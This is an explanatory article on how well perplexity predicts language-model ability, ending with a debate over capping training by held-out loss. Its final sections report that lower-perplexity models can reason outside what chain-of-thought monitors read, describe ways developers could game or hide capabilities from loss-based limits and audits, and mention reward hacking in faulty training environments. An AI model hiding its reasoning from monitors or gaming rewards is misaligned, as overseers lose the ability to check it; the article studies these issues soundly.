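| SparseGPT (pruned) | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (pruned) | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Perplexity ranked the six compressed versions correctly for classification. For numerical questions, it placed GPTQ second, although GPTQ scored below both AWQ and RTN. Perplexity may have overrated GPTQ because GPTQ adjusts the weights to preserve the model's behaviour on a sample of text, and Ye and colleagues took that sample from WikiText, which they also used to measure perplexity. The other five methods were in the right order, so perplexity was still a useful warning of heavy damage.

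The average did not show how uneven the damage was. The version pruned with Wanda kept 71 percent of the original classification score but only 35 percent of the score on numerical questions. The most heavily damaged pruned version also reached the 2,048-token limit on about 45 percent of questions, usually by repeating itself or wandering off the subject, whereas the uncompressed models typically did so on fewer than 4 percent. A perplexity test cannot measure this failure directly because the model doesn't generate text during the test.

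## Does lower perplexity mean better performance on tasks?

Among models trained on the same data, those with lower perplexity usually perform better on tasks, but this often doesn't hold among models trained on different data. Much of the disagreement in the research comes from mixing these two comparisons.

Developers would like to rely on loss because they can tell from a small model's loss whether a new method helps, even when the model scores no better than chance on hard exam questions. Loss also falls smoothly with scale. On a fixed corpus, the reducible loss roughly follows a power law in training compute. With an exponent of −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of it. If task scores depended only on loss, developers could forecast them too.

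### Task scores that follow the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The 12 test tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, included trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and mathematics problems.

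On each task, models with the same loss had about the same score, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained for a short time. For the three main models, the correlation between loss and score was −0.994 on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a trivia test. It was weakest, at −0.829, on the Chinese version of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

The weaker correlations come from tasks where scores stayed flat at first. On MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. A developer who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no sign of the coming improvement. Du and colleagues point out that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable, so the threshold applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. They also used training loss, which should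 be close to held-out loss only if the models rarely saw the same text twice.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 31 public base models from many developers, with different tokenizers, architectures and training data. They measured bits per character on text from June to October 2023, the newest they could get, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They gave every model the same context window of 1,900 tokens. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

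| Ability | Text for measuring compression | Benchmarks include |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Common Crawl pages | TriviaQA, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | GSM8K, MATH |

The correlation between average bits per character and average score was −0.93, and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of 3.1 points.

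That error is small compared with the gap between weak and strong models, but it is large enough to put similar models in the wrong order. If the errors of two models are independent and normally distributed, a model with a predicted lead of 3 points will score lower than the other about one time in four. With a predicted lead of 10 points, that happens about one time in a hundred.

The text also has to match the task. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. When models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, their scores correlated more strongly with compression of a mixture of Python code and mathematics papers than with compression of either alone.

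Some models scored well above the line. The team left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because their unusually low loss on benchmark questions suggested that they had trained on those questions. DeepSeek's coding models also did better than expected, perhaps because their training data was close to the benchmarks, but the team could not check this. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions more generally whether the relationship is linear for code, because code has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions that ordinary language lacks.

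### Equal loss with unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, looked for models with equal loss but different task results. They used masked models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of predicting the next token. They trained them on artificial text, some from a random grammar, some from a simple statistical process, and some from a language model limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the entropy floor and train models until the loss almost reached it.

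For the random grammar, the tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in a sentence. The team froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, a method called linear probing. The lowest possible loss was 3.196 nats.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm task performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
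| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had perfect predictions but the worst task results, because a list of correct probabilities is a poor starting point for the classifier. Larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the training text, and task accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

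Du and colleagues reply that the theory behind these results applies only near the floor, and that large language models are far from it. They also tested models by prompting them, without further training. That difference matters because a prompted model's answers depend only on its output probabilities. Two models at the floor give the same probabilities for text like their training data, so they would respond to prompts like that text in the same way, even if they differ internally.

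When models are further from the lowest possible loss, two with equal loss can make different mistakes, so even their prompted answers can differ. The experiments on artificial text don't show how often this happens with real models.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues published for 46 tasks. They checked whether each task's scores were roughly linear in the loss after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. This was true for only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend.

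The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks with a simple curve, not the share on which equal loss gives equal scores. In Du and colleagues' results, MMLU would probably count as a sudden jump, yet models of all three sizes followed the same curve. A task's score can therefore be hard to forecast from weaker models even if loss determines it.

Experimental details also affected how many tasks counted as irregular. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in a second set of models tested with more answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the second set showed no trend because its losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might look regular with different models or prompts.

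More seriously, the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training corpora. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama using CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on Paloma's 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two training corpora had the same curve of score against loss when the validation text was C4, but training on C4 looked much better when the validation text was the programming languages.

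A likely explanation is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has almost none. A model trained on C4 therefore has to be much better in general to reach the same loss on code as one trained on RedPajama.

### What remains when the data are the same

Holding the training data fixed removes both this last kind of conflict and the conflict with research on data pruning, in which models trained on a selected part of a corpus had higher loss but better task scores.

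Differences in training data do not explain every conflict between perplexity and task performance. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on the same text got different results. Lourie and colleagues note that most tasks did not follow a simple curve even when the training and validation data were both fixed. The 26 models that Bertsch and colleagues studied differed widely on long inputs, though all were trained on the same data.

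Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found a nearly straight line, which is surprising because their 31 models had different training data. One reason may be that developers of general-purpose models use broadly similar mixtures of web pages, code and papers. Another may be that the models differed so much in overall ability that the effects of their data were small by comparison.

### Which changes move the curve?

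The most direct evidence comes from *LLMs on the Line*, in which Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one part of the training set-up at a time. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own models and public ones. Their own models trained on up to about 8 billion tokens, and the standard versions had about 420 million parameters. Some were Llama models, which are Transformers, and others were Mamba models, which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far.

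For each set-up, they fitted a curve (the shifted power law) that uses loss on held-out text to predict loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag, MMLU and the science tests ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. If a change only makes training more efficient, the new models reach a lower loss but stay on the old curve. If the change affects how well models do on the tests at a given held-out loss, the new models form a different curve.

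| What changed | Options compared | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile without copyrighted text | Large |
| Deduplication | The Pile with and without duplicates | Small but visible |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | Minor |
| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | Slight |
| Model size | Various depths and widths | Almost none |
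| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | Almost none |
| Optimizer settings | Two learning rates, two schedules, two levels of weight decay | Almost none |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte when tokenizers differed. One family of public models fell clearly off the curve, contrary to the tokenizer result. They suspect the cause is that these models share weights between their input and output layers, but they did not test this. They also left out runs with an older optimizer, Adam, because most of those runs failed to converge.

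Models with the same loss on held-out text can still differ slightly in their loss on tasks. A Llama and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on its held-out text, but their losses on the correct answers of ARC-Easy were 5.73 for Llama and 5.27 for Mamba. On MMLU, they were 2.24 and 2.14. Differences between corpora could be several times larger.

The result has two further limits. First, the curves predict loss on the answers, not the number of correct answers. One Mamba model, for example, never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the answers fell as predicted. Second, the team tested only conventional ways of training. They cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which a model gains layers during training, which changes how its perplexity translates into accuracy. Holding the data fixed therefore makes the relation much more reliable but does not guarantee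 it.

### When the curves of two corpora cross

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes on corpus A (general web pages) and on corpus B (textbooks and lessons). The developer measures every model's loss on C4 and on the correct answers to a set of exam questions. The table shows invented results, in nats per token.

| Loss on C4 | Loss on the answers after training on A | Loss on the answers after training on B |
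|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Among models trained on the same corpus, those with lower C4 loss always answer better. But an A model with a C4 loss of 2.8 scores worse on the exam than a B model with a C4 loss of 3.0 (2.9 compared with 2.8, where lower is better). The reverse happens before the curves cross, where an A model with a C4 loss of 3.6 does better than a B model with 3.4. A developer who tested only small models would prefer corpus A at equal C4 loss, which would be the wrong choice for large models.

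*LLMs on the Line* reports a similar reversal between two Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. One was trained on C4 and the other on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu.

| Loss on | Trained on C4 | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.66 |
| Five held-out corpora, average | 3.61 | 3.63 |
| HellaSwag answers | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| PIQA answers (everyday physics) | 3.73 | 3.94 |
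| ARC-Easy answers | 6.34 | 5.27 |
| MMLU answers | 5.04 | 2.14 |

The C4 model predicted C4 far better than the FineWeb-Edu model did and scored slightly higher on the two tests of common sense, but the FineWeb-Edu model scored much higher on school and exam questions. Their average losses over five corpora were almost the same, so the average barely distinguished them. No single loss on web text could have ranked this pair correctly for all four tests, because the order depends on the test.

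### Small experiments on a single corpus

If equal loss means equal ability on a fixed corpus, researchers can compare architectures without much computation. They need to find out only which architecture reaches a given loss with less computing power, and don't have to forecast any task score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build a method on this idea, which they call the "perplexity–capability correspondence", in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Lourie and Cho also wrote the 2025 paper on unreliable scaling laws. The two papers are compatible because the earlier one is about predicting task scores, which the new method doesn't require.

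The method depends on careful tuning because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The team fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They found no scaling law with 4 random configurations per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

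As a test case, the team asked where to put a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the signals inside the network at a stable scale. The original design puts them after each main step (post-norm), while later models put them before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm.

The team trained 1,151 post-norm and 384 pre-norm models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters. By their estimates of relative cost, the whole experiment used about as much computing power as four or five runs of a one-billion-parameter model. They proceeded in four steps:

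1. Check that the search has come close to the best configuration for each architecture.
2. Check that larger models are easier to tune, so that scaling up will be safe.
3. Plot accuracy on a few easy tasks against loss, and check that both architectures follow the same trend.
4. Fit a scaling law for each architecture and compare them.

Both architectures passed the third check. Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower loss for the same computing power over the sizes tested. For much larger models, the forecast showed post-norm eventually overtaking pre-norm if the team estimated a separate loss floor for each architecture, but not if both shared one. The team therefore trusts the comparison near the tested sizes but not the forecast for much larger ones.

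The third check can use only tasks on which tiny models already beat chance, such as ARC-Easy, so it cannot show that two architectures will still match on long documents or on tasks that only large models can do.

The main limit, which Lourie and colleagues acknowledge, is that changing the training data breaks the correspondence between perplexity and task performance. The method can therefore be used to compare architectures or optimizers on one corpus, but not to choose which corpus to train on.

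### Loss on the correct answers

Loss on the tasks' answers is a better measure for comparing corpora. The evaluator gives the model a question followed by its correct answer and averages the loss over only the answer's tokens. This still measures prediction, but on text from the task instead of the web.

Perplexity can show progress that accuracy does not. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 5 percent, and the correct answer's probability rises from 1 to 2 to 4 percent as the model improves. The wrong answer remains more likely, so the model chooses it every time and accuracy stays at zero, but the loss on the correct answer falls from 4.6 to 3.9 to 3.2 nats.

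Brandfonbrener and colleagues measured this loss on 11 tasks and found that it fell smoothly as the models' loss on their training corpora fell. On many tasks, each reduction in corpus loss brought a larger improvement than the last. They saw the opposite when they tested models trained on web text on code. They suggest that material such as ARC-Easy's science questions is rare in the training text, so models learn it late.

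Developers can turn the loss on the answers into a forecast of accuracy in two steps. The first curve predicts the loss from computing power. The second predicts accuracy from the loss L:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which the model reaches half of that gain, and k sets how steep the rise is. With b = 25 percent, a = 75 percent, k = 4 and L₀ = 1, a fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.0 raises accuracy by only about one point, to 26 percent. A further fall to 1.0 raises it to 62.5 percent. Steady progress in loss can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy. Lourie and colleagues mention that Meta used task losses of this kind in forecasting for Llama 3.

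Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well results from small models predict which corpus is best for training larger ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora included C4, RefinedWeb, several versions of Dolma and many filtered mixtures. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the second and third seeds early at all sizes below the largest to save computing power.

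The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better one-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and used roughly 2 percent of the compute. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better with the same compute. Some errors are unavoidable because the large models' accuracy varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks for some corpora.

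Very small models were enough to rank corpora for the ARC-Easy test, but ranking them for HellaSwag took much larger models. For BoolQ, the predictions were hardly better than guessing until the models were almost as large and well trained as the target models.

Replacing accuracy with the probability that models assigned to the answers helped most at small sizes. With measures of this kind, the team could predict more than 80 percent of the comparisons on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests using 0.01 percent of the computing power used to train the target models, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters.

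But a model can have a lower loss on the correct answers and still be unable to tell them from wrong ones. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 1 to 4 percent while that of a wrong answer rises from 2 to 10 percent, the loss falls but the model still chooses a wrong answer. In *DataDecide*, the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, was also a good predictor for small models on several tests. Much of the early signal may therefore come from familiarity with the subject and wording of the answers.

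This may also explain the apparently contradictory finding by Du and colleagues that the jump on MMLU remained when they replaced accuracy with smoother measures. One of these, the Brier score, depends on how the model divides its probability among the four options, and it was no better than chance until the loss fell to 2.2. A model can get steadily better at predicting exam language long before it can choose the right option.

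### Choosing data by correlation

Developers could also use the relation between loss and scores to select training data. They would measure many existing models' loss on text from thousands of websites and look up the models' scores on the target task. They would then rank the sites by how strongly lower loss correlates with higher scores, and train on the top-ranked sites. Ranking the sites requires no new training runs. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that the ranking can be useful, because the strength of the correlation depended on how well the text matched the task.

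Strong models predict almost all text better, so perplexity on nearly every site will show some correlation with task scores. Only the differences between sites are informative, and they are noisy when there are few models. With 31 models and 10,000 unrelated sites, the strongest correlation would reach about 0.6 by chance. A correlation also doesn't show that training on a site would improve the score. To test that, a developer would still need to train a few small models on the selected text and compare their answers with those of models trained on a random selection.

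### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

Most people use models that have been trained further after pretraining, and a base model with lower loss doesn't always perform better after that training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before this instruction tuning, the model kept improving on every task up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on ARC. It performed at the level of the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion.

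Springer and colleagues explain this by a growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of C4, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on C4. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Pretraining | Perplexity before the change | Increase from the change | Perplexity after the change |
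|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
| Medium | 20.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 |
| Long | 19.5 | 4.0 | 23.5 |

Perplexity before the change keeps falling, but the medium run gives the best result afterwards. Fine-tuning small models on mathematics, code or question answering had a similar effect when the learning rate was high enough. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but also limited how much the model could learn from the new data.

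These small experiments avoid a flaw in the OLMo-1B comparison. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from different points in one run, so they also differed in their final learning rate. The small models each completed a full learning-rate schedule, and the effect remained.

It is less certain how far this decline applies to larger models. The team did not see it in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained for long enough.

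Springer and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that training beyond the point where loss levels off improved task results and made models less sensitive to changes in their weights. Liu's models were close to the lowest possible loss on simple artificial text, while Springer's were trained on natural text and were still improving. Loss did not predict how well a model would adapt in either case. A developer choosing a checkpoint for fine-tuning should therefore fine-tune several and compare the results, instead of taking the one with the lowest loss.

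## Can held-out loss compare laboratories or set limits on training?

Outsiders cannot measure the loss of a leading closed model, because its developer releases neither the base model nor its probabilities. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own measurements on held-out internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. The values are low because code is much easier to predict than prose.

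Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to the passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. He wants developers to slow down together by adopting "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

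His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, found that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning would therefore miss more of a model's reasoning as loss falls.

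机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, lists Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't run out of hard questions as benchmarks do, and may be an early sign of abilities that nobody tests for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and may carry risks of its own.

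### Why private code?

A private codebase avoids the leaks that make C4 unsuitable for this purpose, since code that never left OpenAI's servers won't appear in Common Crawl. OpenAI can keep it out of training without searching trillions of tokens for copies. OpenAI has also used the same text for every model since GPT-3.5, so the entropy floor is the same for all of them.

Because the test text is secret, nobody outside OpenAI can inspect it or repeat the measurement. One company's code is also a narrow sample, and progress on it may not match progress on web pages or scientific papers. Secrecy also does not rule out every leak. Engineers keep and edit old functions for years, so if OpenAI trained a model on later versions of its codebase, the training data could include much of the test text in slightly altered form.

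### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model, whose loss was 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, reaching Pachocki's range in early 2027. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

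However, the earlier rate of 0.022 nats per year describes those years poorly. It adds up to a fall of about 0.08 nats from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was already that large. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's loss dropped with GPT-4, stayed nearly level apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

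Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead, because each doubling of training compute reduces loss by less than the one before. Unless the bend is an artefact of the measurement, OpenAI must have increased its compute unusually fast, found better methods or changed its training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The newer models would lie on the old curve of loss against compute if OpenAI had simply used more compute, and below it if its methods or data had improved.

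### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects it might be. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and mentions two weaknesses in the data: OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, and the company concedes that the held-out sample is small.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch would have raised the loss per token in 2024 and hidden some real progress. That would make the plateau look flatter and exaggerate the factor of seven, but it would not cause a fall in 2026, which would have required another switch, to shorter tokens. For tokenization alone to lower the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, the new tokenizer would have to split the same code into 19 percent more tokens. This is possible,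 and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of tokens for each model. But a single switch would have lowered the loss all at once, and it fell over several releases.

Sampling noise is a weaker explanation. Every model was tested on the same text, so random errors would be unlikely to produce a run of falls in loss. But a small sample makes the result depend more on its contents. If the sample is mostly one kind of file, a model could improve greatly on that kind and much less on other code.

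Changes in the training data are the most serious possibility. Ord objects that recent models train with more focus on code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Newer models would also have an advantage if the test code uses libraries that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and that advantage would have little to do with better prediction in general.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against Ord's criticism. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using three datasets for each. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and which set he used made little difference to how loss and release date together predicted capability. But the models came from companies other than OpenAI, and he did not test for a bend. A direct check would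 be to measure the loss of OpenAI's 13 base models on newly written prose, but only OpenAI can do this or allow others to.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, developers can easily make it look worse, and limiting it could push them towards more dangerous training.

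Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore don't show that it is ahead of OpenAI. 机器之心 reports Anthropic's losses as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.225 for an internal model in November.

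The unit alone could determine which model ranks higher. If Anthropic's figures were in nats per byte and both companies used the same code, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 nats per token would have to be converted to nats per byte. The result would be 0.254 if its tokens averaged three bytes and 0.190 if they averaged four. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, has a loss of 0.237, so it would be ahead in the first case and behind in the second.

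Comparing percentage changes removes the difference in units but not the difference in loss floors. From April to November 2026, Anthropic's loss fell by 10 percent, counting the internal model. At METR's rate, OpenAI's fell by about 11 percent over seven months. The recent declines are similar, and OpenAI's trend bends more sharply mainly because its loss had fallen so little before. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 per year from Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets and by about 0.043 per year from April to November 2026, which is 2.4 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller without the internal model.

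A second company, using different code and a different tokenizer, also sped up, so the speedup at OpenAI is less likely to be an accident of its tokenizer or sample. This does not rebut Ord's point about code, because both companies may have shifted their training data in the same direction.

Better methods probably explain much of Anthropic's progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. That figure is the threshold at which California's and New York's AI safety laws apply, so a limit on computing power would miss many leading models. Kaplan argues that loss now reflects ability much better than total training compute does, but he objects to using loss alone.

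### Later training does not show in the loss

Developers measure the loss of the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't reflect any improvement from that training. Measuring again at the end would not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding a correct proof or a working program, not for predicting the next token of existing text. It can even raise the loss on ordinary text while the model gets better at its tasks.

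Kaplan's data include several models with nearly the same loss but very different abilities. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Base-model loss, on its developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
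| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which went through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o. A training limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's August model likewise had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower score. Scores are less comparable between the two companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

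The two measures also differ in timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat for well over a year afterwards. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the ECI did not accelerate to the same degree.

Ivanov estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on loss. He fitted a linear model that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's tokenizer-adjusted loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at best slow progress to 52 percent of its usual pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

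The true share may be higher. Ivanov used text written after every model's training cutoff. The gap was longest for the oldest models, so their losses probably overstate how badly they predict in general. Correcting for this would increase the gain at equal loss. More importantly, the open models were developed without any limit. A company that could no longer improve its base models would move researchers and computing power to later training, which might speed up progress there. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think that current base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

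### Making the number look worse

If limits on training were based on held-out loss, developers would want a high loss instead of the usual low one, and a high loss is much easier to get. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Paloma's C4 baseline had a similar but unintended fault with curly brackets.

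An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a developer subject to a limit would need to raise the loss only slightly. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z, and the model's loss on each of those tokens rose by 30 nats, the average loss would rise by 0.03 nats, which is as large as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's newer internal model.

A developer could also raise the loss without meaning to cheat. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and formatting the test text slightly differently from the training data. These changes don't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Customers never see a base model's loss, so a worse figure doesn't reduce sales. To make a finished model score worse on a capability index, however, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about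 the results.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could surely raise perplexity with only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but considers a base model's perplexity harder to distort than most other measures. Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, then train the model briefly to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. If the model had only learned to avoid using an ability, it should recover it quickly.

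The audit would be harder if the developer had an honest reason for the change. A company might train models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in blanks, which would make next-token loss a weaker measure of their ability. Larsen and colleagues concede that what counts as gaming may be unclear in such cases. They still expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and developers to improve the standard over time.

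#### Adjusting for the tokenizer

Davidmanheim raised a related objection on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token, so any fixed minimum loss per token would bind Anthropic first. Suppose the minimum is 0.70 nats per token. OpenAI's model has a total loss of 760 nats on a text that its tokenizer splits into 1,000 tokens, and Anthropic's has a total loss of 800 nats on the same text split into 1,300 tokens. The losses per token are 0.76 and 0.62, so only Anthropic's model would break the limit, although it predicts the text less well.

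Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, who work at OpenAI, replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment is not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, since measuring loss in bits per byte would put both models on one scale. Davidmanheim still objects that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

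### Would a limit on loss make training safer?

Kaplan's most far-reaching objection is that a limit on pretraining could increase the danger. Developers would apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might also move ordinary next-token training into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its users want. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

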